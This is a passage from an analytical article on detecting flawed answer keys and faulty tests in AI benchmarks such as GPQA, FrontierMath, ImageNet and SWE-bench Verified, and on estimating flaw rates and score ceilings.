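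Land and Bikel suggest another explanation, that weaker models guess while stronger ones all choose the same plausible wrong option. GPQA's writers tried to create such options. But this explanation holds only if the keys are right, which is what is in doubt. The six questions are close in number to the seven of 198 that *FindTheFlaws* marked as unreliable after experts had read the solutions. It would be easy to compare the two lists to see whether any question failed both the human check and the statistical one.

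### Correlations between questions

Truong and colleagues had used a simpler signal in November 2025. It compares questions two at a time and does not estimate abilities. Suppose that 100 models answer two sound questions, with these results:

| | Second question right | Second question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First question right | 60 | 10 |
| First question wrong | 10 | 20 |

Models that get one question right tend to get the other right too. Multiplying along the diagonals gives 60 × 20 = 1,200 and 10 × 10 = 100. Their ratio is 12, which indicates a strong positive relationship. If the second question has two options and its key is wrong, its columns swap and the ratio becomes 1/12, which indicates an equally strong negative relationship.

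The tetrachoric correlation puts this relationship on a scale from −1 to 1. It assumes that each answer depends on a hidden continuous quantity, such as how well the model understands the question, and is right when that quantity passes a threshold. The correlation is between the hidden quantities for the two questions. In the example it is roughly 0.76 for the sound pair and −0.76 after the key is reversed. A question's score is the average of its correlations with all the others, and the questions with the lowest scores go to reviewers.

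Truong and colleagues prove that the correlations cannot be negative if one underlying ability determines the chance of success on every question. If a benchmark tests several skills, a sound question with a correct key can have negative correlations. For example, models that are weak at physics might do better than others on a tax law question in a physics test.

For each of nine benchmarks, the researchers gave the 50 most suspicious questions to reviewers, who included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and one of the makers of the benchmark under review. On the benchmark with the highest share of flawed questions, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. One ThaiExam question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The correct answer is seven, but the keyed answer is three, probably because the software that read the printed exam confused two similar Thai numerals. A question in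 an AI safety benchmark asks for a story about a "bird" who is a technology entrepreneur, where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks.

On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 flawed questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed in their earlier revision, probably partly because that revision did not count grading faults as flaws. With those faults included, about 30 of the first 100 questions were flawed, so 50 questions picked at random would have included about 15 flawed ones. Precision is impressive only to the extent that it exceeds that rate.

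The exact choice of statistic seems to matter little. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compared many statistics by how often each ranks a random flawed question above a random sound one. On GSM8K, the figure was 87% for the tetrachoric correlation, for the discrimination parameter of a two-parameter IRT model and for the new measure they propose. On high school mathematics questions from MMLU, the new measure reached 91% and the other two 77% and 71%. The lists of flaws came from the two earlier audits, and some of those flaws were found only because a tetrachoric correlation flagged them, which probably favours that statistic and others like it. Hardy and colleagues also stress that a low score shows only that a question does not fit with the rest, not whether its key is wrong, it is ambiguous or it tests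 something else.

The number of models matters more. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to 57, precision in the top 100 only fell from 98% to 97%, but it was 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. Public data for hard benchmarks often come from nearly as few models. One public response matrix for Phan and colleagues' benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, covers 19 systems and 1,792 questions, but 61% of the cells are empty, so the average question has results from about seven systems, one of which combines the answers of several models.

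### Replacing the wrong options with cities

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, August 2026) uses the probabilities models give to each answer option instead of whether their answers are right or wrong. Song and Park recorded these probabilities for three small open models. For each question, they plotted the probability of the most likely option against how evenly the rest was spread over the others, and called the resulting plot a landscape. The landscape describes a whole benchmark reasonably well, but the three models hardly agreed on which individual questions had an even spread, so the researchers needed another way to find flaws.

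Song and Park replaced all the unkeyed options with names of cities. This made almost any question easy, and accuracy on MMLU rose from 60% to 99%. Questions that the models still missed were suspicious. Across 4,000 questions from four benchmarks, 30 failed this test, but they traced 21 of the failures to the city names. In a question of the form "all of these are mammals except", for instance, every city is a correct answer. The other nine questions had possible flaws of their own.

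Expert reviewers for MMLU-Redux had also checked 373 of the MMLU questions and found nine flawed. The city test flagged two of the nine and no sound questions, so its precision was 100% and its recall 22%. When the researchers added the verdicts of a small language model, the two methods together flagged 11 questions, including four of the nine flawed ones. Recall rose to 44%, but precision fell to 36%.

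These figures are very uncertain because they are based on only nine flaws. The 95% Wilson intervals are 6% to 55% for the first recall and 19% to 73% for the second. The sample also has fewer flaws than expected, since MMLU's overall flaw rate of 6.5% implies about 24 in 373 questions.

We should expect low recall from this design, though. When a key is wrong, the cities replace the correct answer along with the other options. The wrong key is then often the only sensible option left, so the models choose it and the question passes. The method should be better at finding keys that make no sense at all, such as fractions that a spreadsheet has turned into dates.

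### From flagged items to a flaw rate

A list of suspicious items is useful for repairing a benchmark, but its length is not the number of flaws. Some flagged items are sound, and some flawed items have normal results. The overall flaw rate is

ρ = f × v + (1 − f) × u,

where f is the share of items that the test flags, v is the flaw rate among those and u is the flaw rate among the rest.

Land and Bikel report both rates. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the 874 flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, and 3% of the other 18,290. The total is

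874 × 0.81 + 18,290 × 0.03 = 708 + 549 = 1,257,

or about 1,260 flawed items and a flaw rate of 6.6%. The test missed 549 of them, or 44%. Because the 3% is a rounded figure, the true total of GPT-5.4's verdicts could give a flaw rate anywhere from 6.1% to 7.0%.

The items dropped before the fit hardly change this rate. If all 137 ties and the 27 items that every generative model missed are flawed, and the items that every model got right are all sound, the rate over all 20,986 items is 6.8%.

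The estimate depends heavily on u, because unflagged items make up more than 95% of the set. If none of them were flawed, the overall rate would be only 3.7%. If 10% were flawed, it would be 13%. The flagged list and its 81% precision would be the same in both cases. An audit that reviews only flagged items therefore cannot estimate the overall flaw rate, so reviewers also have to check a random sample of unflagged items.

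About 97 out of 100 checks of unflagged items will find nothing, but these checks give the most information about the total. Suppose reviewers check 300 flagged items and learn the flaw rate among flagged items to within about 4 percentage points. An error of that size would change the overall rate by only 0.2 points, because so few items are flagged. If they check 300 unflagged items and find nine flaws, the interval for u, the flaw rate among unflagged items, is 1.6% to 5.6%, which puts the overall rate between 5.2% and 9.0%.

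The flags still make the estimate of the overall error rate more precise. Checking 50 flagged items and 300 unflagged ones gives a margin of error of about ±1.9 percentage points, compared with ±2.6 for 350 items chosen at random from the whole benchmark. The margin is smaller because reviewers set the number of flagged items in the sample instead of leaving it to chance.

The judge also has to be more reliable when flaws are rare. If GPT-5.4 wrongly rejects just 2% of sound items, about 360 of the 549 flaws it reported among unflagged items are false alarms, and the overall rate falls to about 4.7%. GPT-5.4 may also have missed some real flaws. The strong models' answers usually match the key on unflagged items, so GPT-5.4 is given good arguments for the key and perhaps only weak ones against it. The 3% is a rough guess unless people check some of the unflagged items without seeing the models'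 arguments.

The test flagged fewer than 1% of the mathematics questions but 32% of the hardest chat items in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, so the 6.6% figure does not describe any particular benchmark. Those chat items pair a very short response with a detailed one that contains a planted error. The key always marks the short one as better, even when it is a single sentence that does not do what the user asked. RM-Bench also reuses each prompt in several versions, so one bad label can count several times.

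For GPQA, the same rates would give about five flawed questions among the six flagged and five among the other 159, or 6% in total. This falls between the 3.5% and 8% from earlier reviews, but the agreement is little more than a coincidence, because the 81% comes mostly from prompts that an ordinary reader can judge, and false alarms are likely to be more common when the questions are hard.

### Tempting wrong answers

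Right and wrong answers alone can't distinguish a question with a wrong key from a correctly keyed question that misleads better models. For example, on a difficult physics question with a correct key, weak models guess, so a quarter of them match the key. Better models apply the topic's standard formula, which doesn't hold in this case, so nearly all of them choose the same wrong option. The match rate then falls as ability rises, as it would with a wrong key.

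They can be told apart only when some model is good enough to solve the question. In the example with 120 models, adding two much stronger models that both match the key would reverse the result. A curve with d = 1 can stay flat at 15% and then jump to 100% for the two new models, while under a curve with d = 0 both matches would have to be flukes. Land and Bikel recommend repeating the analysis as stronger models appear, which would clear sound questions of this kind.

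Two models that had memorised the answers would have the same effect on a key that really is wrong. One reward model in the study, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its training data came from 40 million pairs of responses in public datasets, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. Its developers may also have tuned it to do well on the benchmarks. A few such models near the top of the ability scale could hide many wrong keys.

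Tempting wrong answers are common. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model with a separate curve for every option, using answers from 189 AI models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They counted the wrong options that were the most likely choice at some level of ability. Newer benchmarks tend to have more of these options, and many recent ones average more than one per question. The AI models had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made them more likely to choose these options. The researchers also assumed every key was right, so some of the options they counted as wrong may be correct.

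Fitting a separate curve to each answer option could help distinguish a wrong key from a tempting wrong answer. In the basic version of this model, the chance of choosing option k is proportional to e^(aₖθ + cₖ), where θ is ability, so the option with the largest aₖ becomes the most likely choice once ability is high enough. A tempting wrong answer is chosen more often as ability rises, then less often as stronger models choose the key. If the key is wrong, the rival option is chosen more and more often, up to the strongest models. Fei and colleagues use the curves to measure ability, but the same fit could identify questions where the key does not have the largest aₖ. This would still require models strong enough to choose the correct answer over the tempting one.

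Until then, flagging sound questions by mistake makes a benchmark look more saturated than it is. Suppose a model misses ten questions and the test flags eight of them. If five of the eight are sound questions that every current model gets wrong, the model still has seven questions to gain, not just the two that weren't flagged. Removing the flagged questions would also delete the ones that best separate future models from today's.

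GPQA can be used to see how often this happens. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model the study mentions in describing its strongest judge, misses only about seven Diamond questions. Experts could look at its answers to the six questions that IRT flagged. If it now matches the key and they can follow its derivation, the question was a trap. They would have good reason to check the key first for any question where it still gives the rival answer.

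## FrontierMath and other unsolved questions: too hard or wrong?

When every model misses a question, item response theory can barely distinguish a sound question that is too hard for all current models from one with a wrong key that no good model will ever match, so the question's upper asymptote could be 1 or 0. Yet these questions largely decide whether a benchmark is saturated.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions whose answers are twelve-digit numbers. The best model solves 90, and other models have solved four of the ten it misses. Those four are almost certainly sound, because a model would rarely match the answer key by luck, so the best model has at least four real failures. The error ceiling is between 94%, if the other six questions are all flawed, and 100%, if they are all sound. Unless models have repeated a writer's mistake, the ceiling is at least as high as the share of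 questions that some model has solved.

Further failures by models do little to settle the other six. Even if the models all give the same answer, they may be making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models often do this on MMLU. Like the questions that passed HLE's model test, an unsolved set contains a higher share of flawed questions than the whole benchmark, and this share grows as models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions are flawed and all models miss the same 80% of those. If they also miss the same 40% of the sound questions, flawed ones make up about 10% of the unsolved set. If they miss only 10% of the sound questions, the flawed share rises to 30%, and if they miss 1%, it reaches 81%.

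### 165 problems solved at least once

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can run Python code while it works. It answers by submitting a short program that returns the result, often a large integer. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 290 of them private, and 50 harder problems in Tier 4.

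In October 2025, the best score on a single run of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once.

The models mostly solved the same problems. The researcher sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two of them. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that nothing else had solved, while ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because only it could search the web.

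### From 57% to a limit of 70%

To estimate what share of the problems could be solved with more attempts, the researcher looked at how much that share grew each time the number of attempts doubled.

| Attempts per problem | GPT-5 | Gain | ChatGPT Agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
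| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Each gain was about one percentage point smaller than the one before. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain another 0.5 points from 64 attempts and then stop. ChatGPT Agent would gain about 3 points, then 2, then 1, for a total of 6. Assuming the two models would solve different new problems, Epoch AI added 7 points to the 57%. It allowed another 6 for all the other models, which gave a limit of 70%.

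That left 30% of the problems. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% and had estimated 7% when it released the benchmark, so to be cautious it assumed that 10% had errors. The remaining 20%, or about 58 problems, were "likely out of reach for current models".

The last subtraction is the weak point. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the share it can expect to solve at least once in N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ over all problems. A problem with a wrong key has a pᵢ of zero and adds nothing to this average, however large N is, but the same is true of a sound problem that the model can't solve. Plotting the average against N therefore helps estimate how many problems stay unsolved, but not how many of those have wrong keys. The split between 10% wrong and 20% hard came entirely from the assumed error rate.

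Even the flattening is uncertain. The researcher ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none, so there can't be many unsolved problems that it would solve with just a few more attempts. But if each of the ten problems had ten steps, and GPT-5 got each step right half the time, it would solve each problem on average once in 1,024 attempts. The chance of seeing no success in 1,000 attempts would then still be 38%.

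### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
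| Problems in the original version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

This is about four times the rate that Epoch AI had called cautious. Epoch AI had some evidence for its earlier figures, because second reviews it arranged for a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Since the sample was random, its selection can't explain a gap this large, so the reviewers must have missed most of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", which suggests why. A slip in one line of a long derivation changes the final integer completely, but a mathematician reading the writer's solution can easily overlook it. Solving the problem from scratch would be more likely to expose the slip, but that takes people hours or days.

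By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Between 118 and 128 of the 290 had errors, depending on how many of the ten public problems did, which leaves 162 to 172 sound problems. If no model could match the answer key on a flawed problem, at most seven of the unsolved problems were sound, not 58, and the rest were wrong rather than too hard.

Models probably matched some flawed answer keys, for example by reading a misprinted condition as the writer had meant it. Each such match means that one more of the unsolved problems was sound. But for 58 of the unsolved problems to have been sound, models would have had to match 43% to 48% of the flawed keys. That seems too many for errors that Epoch AI considers critical, in a benchmark where guessing rarely works, so most of the unsolved problems were probably wrong.

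Later scores show that most of the unsolved problems could be solved, at least after the corrections. When version 2 came out, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, which is about 248 of the 285 private problems. Even if these included all 165 that models had solved by October 2025, the other 83 must come from the 125 that no model had solved. A single model therefore solved at least 66% of those 125 within eight months. Both the model and the corrections contributed to this result, and the published totals don't separate their effects. Epoch AI reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar.

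The corrections also change the meaning of older scores. If models never matched the answer key on flawed problems, the highest possible score on the original Tiers 1–3 was between 56% and 59%. Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had the best FrontierMath score before the new version, at 50%. If that score is for Tiers 1–3, the model was already solving up to 84–89% of the sound problems, which would put the benchmark close to saturation.

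### One miss in 41

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the corrected Tier 4 as 97.6%. The tier has 41 private problems, so the model solved 40. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%.

This result calls for some caution, for two reasons. First, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could help its models. But Claude Fable 5.1 didn't have this advantage and still solved all but five problems, so access can explain at most a small part of the result. Second, models helped find the errors, so reviewers may have adopted some of the models' mistakes, as could have happened in HLE-Verified. This risk is smaller in mathematics, where a reviewer can follow the derivation, and Epoch AI had promised a thorough human review before it released the corrected problems.

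These scores also imply that at most one private problem in Tier 4 of the new version still has an error that matters, unless models' answers match wrong keys. Nobody could have set a similar limit for the original version, because too many of its problems had no solution on record.

### Unsolved questions in other benchmarks

In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), Guo, of Meta, measured how wrong labels accumulate in an unsolved set on a much larger scale. Guo used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 pictures, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. People have relabelled the set twice, so most of the wrong labels are known. Using 103 public image classifiers, Guo applied hundreds of rules that a benchmark maker could use to keep only the pictures that models get wrong, and counted the wrong labels among the pictures that each rule kept.

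In the whole set, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 pictures that all 66 classifiers in the main group missed, 61% have a wrong label. A further 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark would be looking for. Each time a stricter rule halved the number of pictures, the error rate among those left rose by a factor of about 1.4.

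The unsolved pictures still included only about a fifth of the wrong labels. For the rest, at least one classifier agreed with the wrong label, which can easily happen with 66 classifiers and consistent labeling habits. When one model out of many solves a FrontierMath question, that is good evidence that the question is sound, because the answer is a long number. It is poor evidence when a model only has to pick a class.

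ImageNet-Hard is a real benchmark built in this way. Its makers took pictures from seven datasets and kept those that a model called CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. They then removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo found a much higher rate. Of the pictures from ImageNet itself, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers. For pictures from the other sources, one annotator who could not see the existing labels judged 41% of those labels wrong. Correcting for errors the annotator missed raises that figure to 57%.

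When Guo scored the best model against the classes that people had found in each ImageNet picture, its score changed by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2), despite the many wrong labels. Some pictures contain none of the 1,000 classes, so no model could gain a point on them. On others, the model may have lost points it had earned by matching a wrong label, or it may have failed to recognise what is there. A high flaw rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the flaws explain a model's failures, and the small change here is compatible with many real failures.

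Careful selection by people can prevent the build-up of wrong labels. ImageNet-A was also built from pictures that a classifier got wrong, but annotators then picked out clear pictures of single objects. The same blind check found 10% of its labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

In MMGist, flaws explained a smaller part of the unsolved set. Of the 695 image questions that all 12 models missed, Yuan and colleagues found 27.8%, or about 193, defective. The other 502 may well be hard, since current models are still poor at some of these tasks. On visual logic puzzles, for example, the best of 27 models scored 40% even after the researchers had removed the defective questions they found. In terms of the earlier example, all the models miss many sound questions, so flawed ones make up a smaller share of the unsolved set.

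Besides questions that every model missed, the team flagged questions where more than half of the models' answers agreed on something other than the key, where the two most common answers were nearly tied, where answers were widely scattered, or where the software often could not extract an answer. Five models then judged the flagged questions in two rounds, and people checked those that at least three of the models considered defective. This process removed 1,569 questions. At most 193 of them, about one in eight, were questions that every model had missed. An audit of only the unsolved questions would have overlooked most of the defects, much as on ImageNet.

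Physics is close to the opposite extreme. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded leading models' answers. They audited 152 cases from three benchmarks drawn from public sources, and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. After the experts excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points, to between 85% and 95%. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where specialists wrote the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% and Claude Fable 5's from 47% to 76%.

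Part of such a rise comes from removing questions the model failed. If a model solves 50 of 100 questions and auditors exclude 45 of its failures, its score rises to 50 out of 55, or 91%, without the model solving anything new. This correction is right if the 45 questions are flawed. But if auditors look mainly at failures, they leave in the flawed questions whose answer keys the model happened to match, and the corrected score is somewhat too high.

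### Telling a hard question from a wrong one

The best evidence that a question was hard rather than wrong is that a later model solves it with the question and answer key unchanged. The strength of this evidence depends on the kind of answer. If 12 new models guess at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one matches the key is 97%, so a single match is almost no evidence. If the answer is a long number that has never been public, one match is nearly conclusive, unless the answer leaked or the model made the same mistake as the writer.

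A question is more likely to be wrong when several solvers independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key. For example, the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with an error in its statement. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written. They would not have agreed on such a number by chance, so they must have followed equivalent reasoning. Someone still had to work through the statement to confirm the error.

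Scattered answers are harder to interpret. Models tend to make different mistakes when a question is too difficult for them, so scatter suggests a hard question. But an ambiguous question also produces different answers, which is why Yuan and colleagues treat strong disagreement as a warning sign. Reading the solutions helps distinguish the two cases. If the models interpret the question in different ways and then calculate correctly, the wording is at fault.

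If a model's answer is marked correct after a problem is repaired, that is good evidence that the problem was flawed before. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, and when Epoch AI regraded the old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. This evidence is especially clear because the models answered before the repair, so it could not have influenced them. The other problem had a faulty statement. Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, but only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The problem had been wrong, and it was still too hard for most of those models after the repair. When no model can solve a repaired problem, it remains unclear whether the new version is sound.

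A proof is stronger evidence about whether an answer key is right than any pattern of model answers. For the algebraic geometry question in HLE-Verified, a short derivation showed that the old key was wrong. Some newer benchmarks ask for the proof itself. First Proof (2026) gave ten research problems with known solutions to five AI systems in October 2026, and thirty experts graded the anonymous proofs. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system, setting aside flaws in citations and exposition, so the misses by the two leading systems were real failures and not the result of impossible problems.

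*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, has no answer key. It consists of 68 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per question. Its failures on the other 66 can't be due to a wrong answer key. But a person still has to translate each question into Lean, and Brunello and colleagues' results on FOLIO show how often translations into formal logic go wrong. If the translation is wrong, a model might prove something slightly different from what Erdős asked. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because nobody knows how many of these questions can be solved for $300 each.

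Most expert-written questions outside mathematics have no such proof. An expert can't derive what snakeflies eat, and may have to find a better source or repeat an experiment to check the answer. The best substitute is probably to have new experts answer the question without seeing the official answer, which would also help settle GPQA's disputed questions.

### Comparing models that get everything right

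When scores no longer separate models, researchers can also tell whether the models are still improving by studying how they solve the questions they get right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs and several partners, tests this by simulating saturation with past models. For each half-year, the researchers called a question saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They then tried to predict how well new models would do on the remaining questions, using only the new models' correct solutions to the saturated ones.

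The best method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two solutions to the same task and judges which gives more evidence of ability. The researchers convert these comparisons into a score by using older models of known ability as reference points. Over 16 new models in four fields, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26 on an ability scale from item response theory. The error was 5.3 times as high for a baseline that gives every new model the average ability of the older ones. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 units, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Scoring solutions one at a time, or using features such as their length, was not significantly better than the baseline.

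The baseline is easy to beat, because new models are usually better than old ones. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been a harder test. The method also did not beat the baseline in four of the ten half-years tested in mathematics and science. It underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, whose solutions looked unlike any in the reference set. It also depends on the models' reasoning, which many companies don't publish in full. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the solutions, the error roughly tripled in coding and science and nearly quadrupled in cybersecurity.

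Where it works, pairwise judging can show that two models with the same score differ in ability, as we would expect if the benchmark is saturated. It can't show whether the questions they both miss are flawed, because it never uses them. But the researchers tested the method by measuring each new model's true ability on questions that at least one of the three strongest older models had missed, and wrong answer keys are concentrated among such questions. Some came from a corrected set in HLE-Verified, but others came from the ordinary GPQA Diamond. If some of those keys are wrong, a prediction that seems too high may be closer to the truth than the measured score.

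## SWE-bench Verified: when the answer key is a set of tests

A FrontierMath problem has one correct answer, but programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. Coding benchmarks therefore use a set of tests as the answer key, running the model's code and checking how it behaves. The tests are faulty if they reject code that does what the task asked. In SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most cited measures of coding ability, an audit found faults in at least 16% of the tasks. Several models now pass more than 95% of the benchmark's tasks.

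### How hidden tests grade a repair

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task began as an issue, which is a short bug report or feature request. A programmer later resolved the issue and added tests to confirm that the change worked.

The benchmark gives a model the issue and the project's code from before the issue was fixed. The model edits the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and must pass after the edit. Others pass on the old code and must still pass, to show that the edit has not broken anything else. The model solves a task only if every test passes. In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

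The original programmer wrote the tests with one fix in mind, so the tests may reject a different fix that is just as good. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A form field for choosing dates crashed when it received an extremely large year, month or day. The issue calls for fixing the crash but doesn't specify what the code should return instead. The test passes only if the code returns exactly the text "0-0-0". A model could reasonably return the values the user submitted, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but it would fail the test.

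An overly strict test still accepts some correct solutions, unlike a wrong answer key in a quiz. A perfect solver who has never seen the test may therefore pass by happening to choose the same implementation details as the original programmer.

### What 93 developers filtered out

In 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators set out to remove the unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3, or any other major problem, was enough to exclude a task.

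The developers objected to the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, leaving about 540, and chose 500 of those for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

Rejecting a task if any of three developers objects should catch most flaws. If each developer had caught 70% of the flaws, like the imaginary HLE reviewers, only about 5% of the surviving tasks would have been flawed. The later audit found more than three times as many. Either each developer caught less than 70% of the flaws or they tended to miss the same ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests they missed flaws because a test can look reasonable until it is run on a solution that its writer did not anticipate, and a reviewer who reads the test may not think of that solution either.

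### The audit of 138 tasks

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

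| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the task does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. This name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working fix without a function of that name causes an error before the tests start. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer resolved three issues at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

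The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. In its summary, OpenAI attributes all of them to tests that reject correct solutions. Counting only the two kinds of faulty test in the table gives 75 tasks, or 15%. If the reviewers' verdicts are right, both figures are minimums, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

### Why the 59% does not apply to the other tasks

The 59.4% fault rate is probably too high for all 500 tasks, where it would mean 297 faulty ones. OpenAI audited only 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. o3 consistently passed the tests for the other 362 tasks. Those tests may reject some correct solutions, but they accept at least one that a model readily writes.

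Aggarwal and Hu measured how strongly the flaws are concentrated in tasks that AI systems rarely solve. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the issue and tests for every task and judge whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. Both flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries on the public leaderboard had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved. Most of that 5% may be false alarms, because the models also flagged 4% of a set of tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be fine.

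If 5% of the unaudited tasks are flawed, they add 18 to the 82 that OpenAI found, for a total of 100, or 20% of the benchmark. That is close to the 23% that the two models flagged. Correcting the 23% for the models' error rates hardly changes it, although Aggarwal and Hu measured those rates on clear-cut cases.

The researchers also checked the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches (sets of edits) that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. A looser test will accept more patches even if the original was fair, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference supports the flags, but it does not prove that every patch that now passes is correct.

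An earlier analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), gave a much lower estimate, that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best entries had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Applying this rate to all 85 unsolved tasks gave a flaw rate of 6% for the whole benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved raised the flaw rate to 10%.

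The two audits differ mainly in how often the reviewers found fault. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were flawed, that would be 48 tasks, just under 10% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain found a smaller share of flawed tasks than OpenAI did, even though they tried to be strict and their tasks were probably harder, which should have made flaws more common. OpenAI's larger teams may have thought of more solutions that the tests would reject, or they may have objected to smaller faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its current page on the benchmark, labels it "Flawed" but still gives the 5–10% estimate.

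### From 81% to 97%

At a flaw rate of 16.4%, a solver that never passes a faulty set of tests can score at most 83.6%. The best score in February 2026 was just below this, and models seemed to have reached the ceiling. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had expected scores to level off well below 100% and had been unsure that 93.9% was possible.

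Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), updated on 1 September, ranks Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Sixteen models scored above 83.6%, the share of tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 that OpenAI did not find faulty, it must have passed the tests on at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones, a minimum match rate of about 82%. GPQA Diamond's best score may also imply a high match rate, but on only about 16 flawed questions.

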